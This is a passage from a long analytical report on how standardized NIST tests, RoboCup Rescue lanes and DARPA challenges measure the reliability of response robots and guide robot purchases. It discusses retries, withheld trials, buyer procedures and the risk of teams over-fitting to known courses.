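| 70% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
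| 80% | 19.5% | 29.4% |
| 90% | 70.3% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 99.7% |

The table also shows why banning second attempts would be unfair to good robots. A robot with 95% reliability on each of 20 tests has only a 37% chance of passing all 20 the first time. With one retry per test, its chance rises to 94%. A mediocre robot gains much less, since it would have to be lucky on many tests. Retries are dangerous for a buyer when a robot is good at most things but weak at one essential task, because it then has to be lucky only once.

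Retries can raise a score through learning as well as luck. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models controlling a simulated robot arm on tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that opens the unexpected way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50% of first attempts and 86.7% within three. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the rate within three would be 87.5%, so these two numbers alone are not evidence of learning. The researchers therefore gave the models some retries with no memory of the earlier failure. The models did consistently better when they kept their memory, which suggests that some of the improvement came from learning.

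NIST's procedure has no such control. A developer who adjusts the robot's driving settings after a failed trial may have made it more reliable, or may have just been luckier on the second run. NIST's form and the video's file name both include the trial number, and a buyer who sees "trial 4" should have less than the form's 80% confidence in the pass.

### The expert operator and the missing result

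Letting the manufacturer choose the expert operator also keeps it from blaming a bad score on the driver, as it could if NIST used its own staff or a randomly chosen firefighter. NIST advises developers not to promise more than their expert achieved. The expert's score also gives buyers a fixed reference for training, since NIST's *Measuring and Comparing Response Robot Capabilities and Remote Operator Proficiency* (2020) treats it as 100% when rating other operators.

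But the 80% target then applies to the robot and its expert operator together. A fire department whose operators drive the robot twice a year should expect more faults, and it can't work out how many more from the binomial calculation. To find out, it would have to repeat the test with its own operators.

Letting developers withhold failed trials makes the published record look even better. ASTM's 2011 stepfield standard was stricter about this than NIST's guide. It required the manufacturer or operator to decide before the test began whether to abstain, typically because the robot was not designed or equipped for the task. Under NIST's guide, the developer can decide after seeing the result. A developer can therefore fail, try again and publish only the pass, although the odds in any one trial stay the same.

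NIST's "ABSTAINED" mark at least shows a buyer that the apparatus was there and that the developer has acknowledged the missing data. If the page were left out, the buyer might assume that the test was unavailable that week.

NIST's advice to count a missing critical result as a failure follows from the developer's incentives. A developer with a good score has good reason to publish it, so a gap is more likely to mean a bad score or a robot that could not attempt the task. A robot without an arm may have an innocent reason to skip a door-opening test, but a team that needs doors opened still cannot use it. The judgement is provisional because the robot can be tested later and pass. If buyers follow the advice, developers gain nothing from hiding a failure on an essential test, although they can still hide how many attempts came before a pass if the buyer doesn't ask for the trial number.

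## Buying robots for Afghanistan and for bomb squads

In 2011, American commanders in Afghanistan wanted a robot light enough for foot patrols to carry and tough enough to throw through a second-storey window. The 15 kg robot that many units had was too heavy. *Army, Pentagon seek small, "throwable" robots* (Osborn, 2011) reports that the commanders hoped for a first delivery of about 4,000. The request went to the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which the Pentagon had created in 2006 to counter homemade bombs. JIEDDO surveyed the robots on the market and had NIST test them.

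### What the buyers spent

JIEDDO chose 27 test methods to represent the work of a very light reconnaissance robot. NIST tested eight robot configurations, weighing between 0.5 and 7.9 kg, from seven developers. JIEDDO then bought robots worth about $32 million, which NIST describes as an initial purchase for field testing in Afghanistan.

In the trade press, Defense Industry Daily's *ReconRobotics’ “throwbot” Micro-UGVs* gives a smaller figure, reporting that JIEDDO spent $22 million on 100 each of four finalists: QinetiQ's Dragon Runner 10, MacroUSA's Armadillo, iRobot's FirstLook and ReconRobotics' Recon Scout XT. Even this seems high for the robots alone. Al Defaiya's *iRobot Wins Order for FirstLook Robots* (2012) puts the FirstLook order at $1.5 million for more than 100 robots, or less than $15,000 each. The Marine Corps paid about $13,500 for each Recon Scout kit that year. At those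 prices, the other two models would have had to average about $96,000 per robot to bring the total to $22 million, so both this figure and the larger one probably include spare parts, training or support.

Bomb squads around Washington, D.C., made the other purchase. Thirteen federal, state and local teams needed robots that could deal with suspicious packages on buses and trains, and chose 29 test methods. Mobility Engineering's *Using Standardized Test Methods to Develop Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, by an engineer at a Texas institute that hosts the tests, describes a competition that the squads held in 2007 with an early version of the methods. Based on the data, the squads jointly spent $1 million on one large and one small model, so that each squad could work with its neighbours' robots. NIST gives no date for the list of 29 methods, so it may belong to a later purchase.

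NIST reports that buyers have used its ground robot tests to specify more than $60 million of robot purchases, all for work against improvised explosives. The web page giving this total was last updated in October 2024 but dates from November 2016, and the total may be equally old. JIEDDO's order could account for about half of it. According to the Service to America Medals profile of Jacoff, American public bodies spend tens of millions of dollars a year on robots for hazardous work. If so, most of that money probably went to robots that buyers had not formally specified with the tests, although some of those buyers may have looked at the scores.

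The Army also bought throwable robots outside the JIEDDO process. In mid-February 2012, it ordered 1,100 Recon Scouts for $14 million under a contract that received one bid. That same week, soldiers at Fort Benning, Georgia, were comparing the Recon Scout with its three rivals in a JIEDDO-sponsored experiment.

### From scores to a shortlist

NIST advises buyers to start from combinations of abilities that real robots have already shown, rather than from a list of requirements, because requirements often conflict. A larger battery, for example, makes a robot run longer but also makes it heavier. In *4 light robots put through paces at Fort Benning* (Little, 2012), Major Joseph Pruitt described the temptation to ask for everything: "Ideally, we want a robot that weighs nothing and does everything." Buyers who insist on everything tend to get a robot that is expensive, disappointing or both.

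The buyer first chooses 20 to 30 tests that describe the whole robot and marks 5 to 10 of them as priorities. In NIST's example for a light reconnaissance robot, the priorities are weight, camera sharpness, inspecting the underside of vehicles, climbing wet steel stairs at 45 degrees, and radio range, especially indoors. Tests of endurance, wading and throwing are also included so that the buyer can spot a serious weakness outside the priorities. More recently, NIST has recommended describing a mission with 10 to 20 tests.

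For each priority, the buyer sets a goal and a minimum. A robot that misses the goal but meets the minimum can still be chosen, so developers can trade one ability for another. The buyer then filters NIST's database of test results to see how many robots each minimum eliminates. The database lets the buyer choose only speeds and other values that tested robots have reached.

If several robots score near an acceptable level on a test, NIST suggests setting the minimum there and using the other tests to distinguish them. The first five or so priorities will usually show the differences. Lowering one demanding minimum can bring several robots back into consideration, and a buyer might take the best three into realistic trials.

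This keeps expectations realistic, but it also lets a buyer adjust the minimums until only a favourite robot is left. NIST recommends the procedure partly as a way to defend a purchase, particularly a "sole source" purchase, in which the buyer negotiates with a single supplier. The defence would be more convincing if the buyer wrote down the priorities and minimums before opening the database and explained any later change.

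Developers have less information than buyers. The organisation that sponsors a round of tests receives charts that name every robot. Each developer receives the same charts with only its own robot named, so it can see how its robot compares with the others without learning which rivals' robots did better.

### Comparing prices and checking deliveries

Test scores leave out the price, which NIST calls "arguably the most important number in the process". List prices are hard to compare because one developer may include an arm or a better radio that another sells separately. In recent purchases, buyers have instead named a sum and asked each developer what it would supply for that amount. For $100,000, one might offer two robots, an arm, a fibre-optic cable and shipping boxes, while another might offer only a basic robot with a simple control unit and a weak radio. The buyer can then judge whether,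 say, an expensive radio is worth more than an arm that scored well.

A fixed purchase price still doesn't include upkeep. Magnuson writes in *Reconnaissance robots' place on battlefields still unsettled* that small robots performed well for American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan but left the military with large logistics bills. NIST does tell buyers to consider the spare parts they already own and the cost of retraining operators on an unfamiliar control unit.

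When the robots arrive, the developer's expert operator repeats the tests that the buyer used to specify the purchase, to check that the factory has delivered machines close to the one NIST tested. NIST suggests that a delivered robot should reach at least 80% of the original score, although buyers can change the figure. This threshold is separate from the 80% reliability target for a trial.

If the original robot crossed a terrain at 50 metres a minute, a delivered one would need to reach only 80% of that speed, or 40 metres a minute. A buyer whose minimum was 45 could therefore accept a robot that was too slow. Similarly, if the original succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts, a delivered robot would need only 24 successes, well short of the usual passing rule. Buyers would be safer if they applied their original minimums to delivered robots as well as the 80% figure.

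### Over the wall

One of JIEDDO's main concerns was whether a robot would keep working after troops threw it over a wall, onto a roof or past an obstacle, and none of NIST's existing tests covered this. The manufacturers already advertised toughness. iRobot had designed the FirstLook to survive a drop of 4.6 metres, and ReconRobotics had designed the Recon Scout to survive one of 9 metres. But the companies had picked those heights themselves, and a robot that survives one drop may not survive ten throws in a row.

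For this purchase, NIST therefore built its test of throwing a robot over a wall. The thrower may use any technique but must stay on a panel with room for about two steps. A coloured disc marks where the robot lands each time. The driving, label-reading and listening tasks after each throw reveal damage that a quick look might miss. For example, a robot with a cracked camera mount might still drive off normally, but its operator would struggle to read the labels.

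The developers were reluctant to throw their own robots, and some tossed them only "haltingly". NIST has not published a list of what broke, but the redesigned wheels and sprockets and the new materials suggest that hard landings were damaging the running gear. One developer added a flight behaviour that NIST calls "a real innovation".

NIST says that the robots JIEDDO eventually received were "clearly more capable and reliable" than the first set, and that without the redesigns they "almost certainly would have failed at some point" in the field. NIST has strong grounds for the first judgement because its staff saw both versions, although it has published no before-and-after scores. The second is a prediction, since nobody sent the first set to Afghanistan.

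The developers clearly prepared for the test, but their changes were mostly the improvements JIEDDO wanted. A wheel that absorbs more shock should help in any fall, not just in the NIST wall test. The rest of the suite also discouraged narrow solutions, because a heavily padded robot might survive the wall test but fail on weight or stairs.

Engineers could still tune a robot so closely to a 2.4-metre wall and flat ground that it would break on rocks or after a longer fall. NIST partly checked for this at a concrete stairwell building, where someone threw the robot onto the roof and it then dropped about 3.7 metres through a skylight. A robot that survived both the wall and the skylight would have shown more than skill at one test. But NIST ran the stairwell as a demonstration, and it keeps loosely run demonstrations out of its database, so the stairwell gave buyers no comparable scores.

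Other robots went through a similar cycle of failure and redesign. Jacoff told Temin of Federal News Network that there was "a lot of abject failure" when developers first tried the tests, and that they then returned with stronger machines. Developers are less willing to fail in front of a customer. Mobility Engineering describes companies lobbying for easier tests when buyers are watching, which turns a test into a demonstration and gives observers a false impression of reliability. NIST reduces this pressure by letting developers withhold failed trials. The Texas institute was also building a set of tests that fitted into shipping containers, so that companies could practise in their own car parks.

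### Buses, silos and trailers

Jacoff compares the standard tests to a team's warm-up exercises and a realistic scenario to its practice match. NIST built many of its scenarios at a disused missile base in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and placed standard eye charts, hazard labels and other targets inside them:

- On a commuter bus, the robot had to find a briefcase, a backpack and a box. They weighed about 5 or 10 kg and lay under seats, on seats and on overhead shelves. The operator sat 150 metres away and tried to remove the heaviest package possible of each type from each location. If the robot couldn't remove a package, it had to disable it on the spot.
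- In an underground missile silo, the robot went down a 40-degree staircase or through a manhole and then searched several rooms with uneven floors. Barrels carried targets on four sides, so the robot had to get all the way around them. The operator worked from the top of the stairs or from 100 metres away with no direct line of sight.
- Under nine parked lorry trailers, the robot looked for ten eye charts and ten suspicious objects. Its operator could be 10 or 75 metres away in direct view, or 100 metres away out of sight.

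Testers can count how many of the built-in targets a robot finds. They can report, for example, that it found seven out of ten objects under the trailers, where an observer at an ordinary demonstration might say only that it "did well". NIST treats such sub-tasks as repetitions within a single run.

Targets within one run are weaker repetitions than laps of a stepfield, however, because one fault can look like many. If the radio fails under the third trailer, the robot may miss everything under the other six. A long staircase can similarly end a silo search before the robot reaches the first barrel. Ten targets in one run therefore provide less evidence of reliability than ten separate runs would.

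NIST acknowledges that the complexity of these settings limits repeatability and reproducibility. Another test centre could buy the same eye charts, but it would struggle to find a matching silo, and wall thickness affects the radio link. Operators also work from different positions depending on their robot's radio range, so one score may come from 10 metres away and another from 100 metres around a corner, which are tasks of quite different difficulty.

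The scenarios are most useful to a buyer after the standard tests have narrowed the field. A bomb squad can take the three remaining robots onto a bus and test whether each can turn in the aisle with a backpack in its gripper. If a robot fails, the squad can return to the standard tests to find out whether the grip, the turning space or the camera caused the failure.

### Did good scores lead to good performance?

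NIST claims that robots that succeed in its tests are much more likely to succeed in the field. This is plausible, because a robot that cannot climb a clean wooden staircase is unlikely to climb a broken one. But I found no published study that compares robots' NIST scores with their later performance in the field.

JIEDDO was buying about 100 each of four robot models for Afghanistan, and all four had scores from the same suite of tests. If the Pentagon had published the models' failure rates in Afghanistan, anyone could have checked whether their ranking there matched their ranking in the Maryland tests. Four models would still have been a small sample, since two random rankings of four match exactly by chance one time in 24. All four had also done well enough to become finalists, so the comparison would have revealed little about robots with poor scores.

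JIEDDO did not rely on the scores alone. According to Osborn, it planned the Afghan trials to find out what soldiers needed, so that it could give industry precise requirements before a larger competition. An unnamed source quoted in Shephard Media's *AUVSI* said that none of the robots evaluated had yet met every mission requirement.

At Fort Benning, 16 soldiers used the four finalists in a series of missions. One sergeant thought a couple of the robots needed minor improvements to cope with Afghan terrain. Major James Collins, who oversaw robots for the unit running the experiment, told Little it was "too early to tell how effective they'll be". Shephard Media's *US prepares micro-UGVs for Afghanistan evaluation* reported that the Afghan assessment would run until June, before a proposed purchase of about 5,000 robots. No public results from the assessment have turned up.

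Audits of JIEDDO show that field data could be hard to get. In 2010, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the organisation had no reliable way to measure the overall effect of its spending. The DoD Inspector General's *Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency Needs to Improve Assessment and Documentation* (2016) examined 95 projects from JIEDDO, by then renamed. For eight of them, which had cost $112.5 million, the agency lacked enough data to judge whether the equipment helped troops. Its director told the auditors that it had run baseline tests on all eight, but these could not show whether the equipment helped.

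One reason was that the Army had disbanded the team that collected data from units in Kuwait, Iraq and Afghanistan. The team worked until December 2013, so it may have gathered unpublished data on the throwable robots. The Pentagon blacked out most of the project names in the audit, so outsiders can't tell whether those robots were among the eight.

*E-IBCT SUGV*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), covers a controlled test and a realistic test of another small iRobot machine in 2010, although neither used NIST's methods. In the controlled test, the robot averaged 339 hours between failures that ended its mission. When an infantry battalion used it in three 96-hour exercises, the average fell to 178 hours, still far above the required 42. But the interval between less serious failures improved from 117 hours to 178.

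In the exercises, soldiers were also supposed to send the robot's pictures over the Army's network, but the equipment took so long to set up that they used it on only 4 of 35 tasks and sent one image in total. A robot could do very well on tests with stairs, ramps and eye charts and still have this problem.

Older field studies suggest that a short trial will also miss many breakdowns. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reviewed 13 studies of search and military robots and found an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. Common causes included bodies and tools that developers had designed and tested for a narrow range of conditions. At a constant failure rate, a robot like this would have only a 2% to 8% chance of failing in any half-hour trial, but would fail one to five times on average over the 20 to 30 hours of a full test suite. A buyer who cares about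 durability should therefore read the repair records for the whole week as well as the score for each test.

Carlson's supervisor was Robin Murphy, a roboticist who took robots to the World Trade Center in 2001 and later to Hurricane Katrina. Murphy also wrote a handbook chapter on rescue robots with Jacoff and others, but I have found no published judgement from her on whether NIST's scores predict field performance. Her account of the World Trade Center shows why the answer depends on which tests are chosen. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy 2004) reports that the robots found no survivors but found many sets of remains, and "performed all their tasks well". But Tom Haus, the fire captain, watched robots at the same site fail to get where his colleagues needed them.

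Both accounts can be true if the robots did well on the searches their operators chose for them but could not cross the worst of the rubble. The robots would have scored high on a test suite modelled on those searches, but a buyer whose tests included the rubble that Haus wanted to cross would have rejected them.

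## RoboCup Rescue: a competition that develops the tests

A prototype test has to be tried with many different robots before anyone can tell whether it works. NIST gets most of this variety from competitions, which it describes as a main driver of its test development. RoboCup Rescue, an annual championship for research teams, has played this role since 2001. Adam Jacoff chaired it from the start while also leading NIST's robot tests, and he now chairs the ASTM subcommittee that votes on them. This overlap lets him take a problem from the arena straight to the people who write the standards, but it also means that the organisers are judging their own tests.

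Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in *SPARC* (2026) that the 2026 championship took place in Incheon, South Korea, with 23 teams. Some of these researchers belong to teams that won there or at a related event, so they know the competition well but have a stake in it.

### The ten lanes

Each lane presents one kind of difficulty. Most of the terrain lanes measure 2.4 by 4.8 metres, and Jacoff's *Fabrication Guide for 2026 in Incheon, Korea* (2026) gives plans for building them from timber, panels and pipes.

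| Lane | What the robot faces |
|---|---|
| Gravel | Loose stones more than 2.5 cm across, in which a turning robot can dig itself in |
| K-rails | Diagonal bars that can tip a robot over or leave it stranded on its belly |
| Stepfield | Blocks 30 cm square at three different heights |
| Ramps | Small ramps that slope 15 degrees in different directions, with optional disks that spin underfoot |
| Center | Narrow alleys set to the robot's own width plus 10 cm |
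| Pallets and pipes | Steps 20 cm high, with pipes along the edges that roll when a robot tries to grip them |
| Avoid | A raised, winding path through five pairs of posts, with a 10-second penalty for each post that falls |
| Doors | Doors to push and pull, with a weight that closes them |
| Stairs | Stairs of up to 45 degrees with bars to steer around, or a climb over stacked pallets |
| Maze | Dark hallways and rooms that the robot must map while looking for objects |

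The lanes resemble NIST's formal tests but do not always match them. The stepfield's blocks, for example, are three times as wide as the posts in ASTM's 2011 standard, so a team cannot present its Incheon result as a score on that test. The alley in the Center lane is adjusted to each robot, although NIST advises buyers to choose a width that suits the building. This adjustment makes the steering equally tight for every robot, but a wide robot that does well may still not fit through a real corridor.

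Organisers can make most lanes harder without rebuilding them. They stack the K-rails in layers of 5 cm, tilt the central floor of several lanes to 15 degrees, or hang triangular panels that narrow the path to 90 cm.

### From single lanes to sequences

The teams spend two days setting up and then two days on preliminary trials in single lanes. A trial lasts 20 minutes under the RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *RoboCupRescue Rules 2026D* (2026). For the first ten minutes, the robot drives from one end of the lane to the other, up to ten times. For the next ten minutes, it does manual tasks, such as reading codes inside pipes or touching targets with a tool. As in NIST's formal tests, the operator cannot watch the robot directly.

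The 2026 rules schedule one trial per team in each lane, plus a last round for teams that failed to score in one or more lanes. Wang and colleagues say four trials per lane is usual. With 23 teams and a new trial every half-hour, four rounds would take 46 hours in each lane, which is too long for two days of competition. The repetition at Incheon therefore came mainly from the ten crossings within each trial.

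A crossing earns 1 point if the robot is driven by remote control and 15 if it drives itself. A remotely driven robot that completes all ten crossings scores 10. A robot that drives itself successfully three times, and needs its operator to finish the other seven crossings, scores 52. The league uses this weighting to encourage autonomy, but it makes a high score weak evidence of reliability. The league then divides each score by the best one in that lane, so the percentage also depends on which rivals entered. Anyone comparing robots from different years would need the original counts.

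In the semi-finals, the strongest teams face longer courses. The rules give the maze and three sequences of three lanes each as examples. One sequence joins the stepfield, the K-rails and the pallets. The robot can take the lanes in any order but must complete all three before repeating one. If it has a 90% chance of getting through each lane, and failures are independent, it has a 73% chance of getting through all three without a failure.

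Sequences also limit how much a team can adapt its robot to one obstacle. Between trials, teams may change anything on the robot except its means of locomotion, whereas NIST requires one configuration for a whole set of formal tests. During a trial, teams may not remove parts such as the arm, so in a sequence the robot has to run three different lanes in the same configuration.

Wang and colleagues tested navigation software on a four-legged robot at the IEEE Legged Robot Challenge, a smaller event that borrows some of the same lanes. With flat floors, the robot succeeded in every autonomous trial and took about three minutes for a round trip. With several floors tilted, it succeeded in 7 out of 10 trials and took four to five minutes, excluding the rotating ramps. With only ten trials, the true success rate on the tilted floors could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. But because the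 robot already succeeded every time on flat floors, only the tilted lanes could show further improvement in its success rate.

### What the standards gain

NIST's *Aquatic Vehicle Tests*, which also describes the general approach to developing tests, gives a figure of up to 100 trials per competition. The timetable for the Incheon competition had room for 230 trials in the preliminaries alone.

The variety of robots matters as much as the number of trials. *Using competitions to advance the development of standard test methods* (2012) argues that experimental robots show how well a test will work for future robots, and that organisers can quickly change an apparatus in response. Legged robots, for example, can fall heavily on terrain that a tracked robot would crawl over, so the 2026 building guide adds a safety rope to each lane so that they can attempt harder settings.

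Other changes for 2026 corrected more ordinary weaknesses. Jacoff replaced the 60 cm walls with 90 cm railings because bigger robots needed stronger barriers. He lengthened the Center lane to match the others and replaced bought pallets with ones built by organisers, probably because pallets vary between suppliers. The guide lists such changes but rarely describes the incidents that prompted them, so outsiders cannot tell how many flaws the competition revealed before a test reached an ASTM ballot.

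The tests still have at least one flaw. Robots can earn points at Incheon by detecting a household magnet, but according to the rules, the strength of these magnets varies by host country. A weak sensor could therefore pass at one championship and fail at the next.

The competition also trains people to run the tests. Each team supplies a proctor, who scores other teams' trials and gains practice in judging faults. Because these proctors are often still learning and are scoring their rivals, the league bases its awards for specific abilities, such as autonomous driving, mainly on the semi-finals, when experienced judges supervise the trials.

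The apparatus often stays in use after the event. According to ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2017), the local hosts of the 2017 championship in Nagoya, Japan, built more than 35 tests that were to go to a new robot test centre in Fukushima. *Arena Fabrication Guide for Salvador, Brazil* (Jacoff and Virts, 2025) describes similar plans for lanes from the legged-robot challenge. One set went to the UK Atomic Energy Authority for work on nuclear waste, and another was to help Japan's atomic energy agency evaluate robots for the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant.

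Teams build copies in their own laboratories too. Sheh and Jacoff's *Best in Class* describes a version for students, including high school students, who can start from free robot designs and compare their results with those of commercial machines. These copies would make it easier to run the missing study of whether different sites get the same scores.

### Practising for lanes that everyone has seen

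The RoboCup Rescue Robot League tells teams to build the tests and practise on them throughout the year. Its *League Overview* describes the championship as the public demonstration of abilities that teams have already measured at home. NIST takes the same view of its standard tests.

The winner at Incheon, Team Dynamics from a university of applied sciences in Wels, Austria, followed this advice. Teams could earn extra points by letting the organisers degrade their radio link. The rules gave the worst settings in advance, which were 5 megabits per second, 10% packet loss and a 100-millisecond delay. TU Dortmund ComNets' *Radio Degradation Challenge powered by ComNets at the RoboCup Rescue World Open* (2026) reports that the Austrian team built its own copy of the degradation equipment from public instructions and tuned its robot at home. Eleven of the 23 teams accepted the challenge, including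 the top three in the final.

This practice probably improved real-world performance as well as the score, because real buildings also delay and drop radio signals. It would be less useful where a thick wall cuts the link completely. The organisers address that case separately by requiring autonomous robots to keep working without a connection to the operator's station.

A more serious concern is that teams are allowed to map every lane except the maze in advance, even for the final. The navigation software that Wang and colleagues released can load an existing map and use it to correct the robot's estimate of its position. Rescuers would not normally have a scan of a building's rubble before sending in a robot. An autonomous crossing with such a map shows that the robot can follow a known route over difficult ground, but not that it could find a route after a collapse.

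Some teams also design their robots around the competition. *Design and Implementation of a Maxi-Sized Mobile Robot (Karo) for Rescue Missions* explains that Karo's builders used the league's framework to decide what the robot needed. They saw this as a benefit because the range of tests forced them to work on every skill. Karo's satisfactory run on the human responders' course suggests that designing for the lanes also prepared it for other terrain, though not for the extra wear.

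Failures also have smaller consequences in the lanes than at a disaster site. *Hector UI* (2025) points out that when a robot breaks or tips over in the competition, its team loses time but can repair it and continue. A reset takes at least two minutes. At a disaster site, the same fall could mean losing the robot. A team might therefore choose a faster robot that occasionally falls, a poor choice for a fire department. In other respects, the lanes are harder than some real workplaces. *Hector UI* describes a contest inside a nuclear power plant where the ground was less cluttered and the main obstacles were stairs, floor openings and narrow doorways.

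This evidence shows that teams prepared for the competition, sometimes in ways that would not help at a disaster. It does not show that anyone built a robot that wins in the lanes but fails elsewhere. No published study appears to have compared teams' rankings with their robots' performance in real emergencies.

The organisers accept that the lanes are artificial. *16 Years of RoboCup Rescue* (Sheh, Schwertfeger and Visser, 2016) defends the standard tests as a compromise between tasks that are safe and simple enough for research and tasks that responders need. The league calls the competition a first step out of the laboratory, to be followed by a long process of making the robots tougher.

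The organisers also point to robots that went on to commercial use. After the 2017 championship, a Washington transit police bomb squad trained at NIST with two newly bought robots, one of which had won an award at the 2006 championship. This is only one favourable example, but it shows a buyer with dangerous work choosing a robot that had done well in the competition.

The 2026 result is also somewhat reassuring, because Team Dynamics won without needing a robot body built specially for the lanes. The team added its own arm to Unitree's A2-W, a commercial robot with wheels on the ends of its four legs.

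### Making narrow preparation less useful

A robot designed only for stairs will not get far in a championship with ten lanes, but specialized robots used to do better. Sheh and colleagues describe an arena where teams chose their own path, so a team whose robot had a good arm could stay on easy ground and collect points there. Specialists still tended to miss the final, and the league encouraged finalists to take them on as partners. Since 2026, a team has had to score in a lane during the preliminaries to "unlock" it for later rounds. This gives every team a reason to try every lane, though one crossing by remote control is enough to unlock it.

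The maze is the best protection against memorising a course. Organisers can change its entrances and layout between trials, and they release the list of possible objects only during the competition. The robot's three-dimensional map then receives a score based on

coverage × 1 / (1 + error)

Coverage is the share of the real maze that appears on the map, and error is the average distance, in metres, between the mapped surfaces and the real ones. A map that covers 90% of the maze with an average error of 20 cm scores 0.75, before any bonus for colour or heat data. The organisers compare each map with their own scan of the maze, so remembering an old layout would not help.

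The league also makes the tests harder as robots improve. Autonomous robots once drove over mostly flat ground. The organisers later added ramps, then obstacles that the robots had to recognise in three dimensions and light fabric curtains that they could push through. After one championship, Jacoff told HSToday that the tests were the same as in previous years but had harder settings towards the end.

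The rules change even in the months before an event. The RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *RoboCupRescue Rules 2026A Draft* (2025) appeared in December, and by June the league had reached version D. Between those versions, it appears to have added a requirement that autonomous robots do all their computing on board. Frequent changes make it risky to perfect a robot for one version of a lane, but they make it harder to measure progress from year to year. The Avoid lane had ten gates marked at 80 cm in the 2025 plan and five at 90 cm in 2026, so a better score in Incheon might only reflect an easier path.

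The competition has become more predictable over time. NIST's *Performance Metrics and Test Arenas for Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes the older format, in which robots started from various points and searched for simulated victims in colour-coded arenas with random mazes. Separate lanes allow more repetitions and make it easier to see why a robot failed. The Nagoya arena still included search scenarios throughout a 400-square-metre maze. Advance mapping is now allowed everywhere except the maze, so the organisers rely on the maze to show how a robot handles a place it has never seen.

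### One robot model for every team

In most RoboCup Rescue trials, a robot can win because of its motors, its software or its driver, and the score does not separate their effects. The league is now developing a second competition, the Standard Platform for Autonomous Rescue Competition (SPARC), in which every team uses the Unitree A2-W. This robot weighs about 52 kg and carries two laser scanners. According to the RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *SPARC* page, the sensors and their positions are the same for every team, but an arm is optional.

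When teams use the same base robot, differences between their scores should mostly reflect their software. Scores can also depend on the arms each team chooses and on its use of remote control, which will still earn points. Wang and colleagues therefore want autonomous and remote-controlled results reported separately.

Organisers also learn less about a terrain when every team uses the same model. If every A2-W fails on a new terrain, they cannot tell whether the terrain is too hard or just unsuitable for that robot's legs. They would still need tracked, wheeled and two-legged machines to find out, which is a good reason to keep both competitions.

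A common robot could be most useful to the standards outside the championship, as the shared reference system that Norton and Flynn recommend. Several test sites that already owned an A2-W could run the same software version on their own stepfields and compare the results, although they would still have to account for wear and differences between individual robots.

SPARC will also make successful software easier to copy. According to the league's page, the top three teams must publish their code, but Wang and colleagues expect the requirement to cover every team. Newcomers could then start from the previous winner's code instead of spending years catching up. Tricks that work only in these lanes would spread just as easily, and the lanes might saturate sooner.

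### Training on a copy of the lanes

Wang and colleagues have published three-dimensional scans of the legged-robot arena in its flat and tilted forms, along with a digital model of the A2-W and terrain files for a simulator. They want to let groups that cannot afford the robot develop software at home and then run it on a machine that the organisers provide. NIST also plans to publish digital models of its new test apparatus for humanoid robots, according to The Robot Report.

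Simulation lets a team practice more. A robot that crosses a wooden lane once a minute makes 60 crossings an hour if nothing breaks, while a computer running 1,000 copies of the lane at normal speed would simulate 60,000. Machine-learning methods can use these attempts to train a controller, the software that controls how the robot moves, by rewarding movements that get it across.

The software that Wang and colleagues used in competition planned a route and left the walking to Unitree's controller. It was not trained on the lanes, although the team adjusted the planner to suit the robot and the test environment. But the published terrain files work with a system designed for robot learning, so other teams could use them to train software on the lanes.

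A controller trained on exact copies might learn where each block and ramp is, instead of how to cross uneven ground. Adjustable settings protect less against this than against human preparation. The K-rails rise in steps of 5 cm and the standard floor settings are flat or 15 degrees, so a computer could practise on every published combination. Tests in the real arena would expose some of this memorisation, because gravel shifts and wood wears in ways that a simulator may not reproduce. A controller that mastered every combination might also have become good at climbing in general.

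Organisers could test this by building a few lanes that match no published plan, such as a stepfield with 25 cm blocks or a floor tilted to 10 degrees. If a robot did well on the usual lane and much worse on an unfamiliar one of similar difficulty, its controller had probably learned that particular lane. The materials are cheap, and teams could still practise on everything else. Wang and colleagues do not propose such a check for SPARC, whose rules are not yet settled.

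## DARPA's robot challenges and the 2026 humanoid benchmark

RoboCup Rescue teams can build and rehearse every lane except the maze. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran two larger competitions in which teams could rehearse less. In the final of its Robotics Challenge (2012 to 2015), one of the eight tasks was a surprise. In its Subterranean Challenge (2018 to 2021), teams did not see the course until their robots entered it. NIST's 2026 proposal for testing humanoid robots makes rehearsal easier, with published tasks and free copies of the apparatus.

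### Eight tasks and one surprise

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, DARPA wanted robots that could work in buildings made for people and use people's tools. According to NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, NIST designed the tests for DARPA's robot challenge in 2013 and 2014 and helped run them.

At the Trials in Florida in December 2013, 16 teams attempted eight separate tasks that DARPA had announced in advance:

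- drive a utility vehicle
- walk across rubble
- climb a ladder
- clear debris from a doorway
- open doors and go through them
- cut through a wall
- close valves
- connect a fire hose

Each task had a 30-minute limit and was worth up to four points, including one for finishing without human intervention. DARPA imitated a damaged network by switching the radio link every minute between a good setting and a bad one with a tenth of the data rate and a one-second delay.

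Gill Pratt, who managed the programme, hoped the robots would do about as well as a one-year-old child. He thought perhaps no team would score half of the 32 points. Four teams did, led by the Japanese company SCHAFT with 27. SCHAFT got full marks on six tasks but only one point for driving. Three teams scored nothing.

The Finals in California in June 2015 were much harder. Robots had one hour to do eight tasks in a row, without a safety rope or a power cable. They had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do the surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs. Each task earned one point, and a team whose robot needed rescuing lost ten minutes. While the robot was indoors, its fast link sent data in one-second bursts with blackouts of up to 30 seconds between them. Only a very slow link stayed open throughout.

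Three of the 23 teams scored all eight points, and DARPA ranked them by time. KAIST from South Korea won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, followed by IHMC Robotics in 50:26 and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue in 55:15. The median score was 4, and four teams scored nothing.

The surprise task was to pull down a lever on the first day and to move a plug between sockets on the second. The surprise was mild because teams knew the task would involve the robot's hands and had already practised on valves and drills. A human operator could also look at the new object through the robot's camera and work out what to do. Success therefore showed that the operator and the control software could adapt to a new task, but not that the robot could do so alone.

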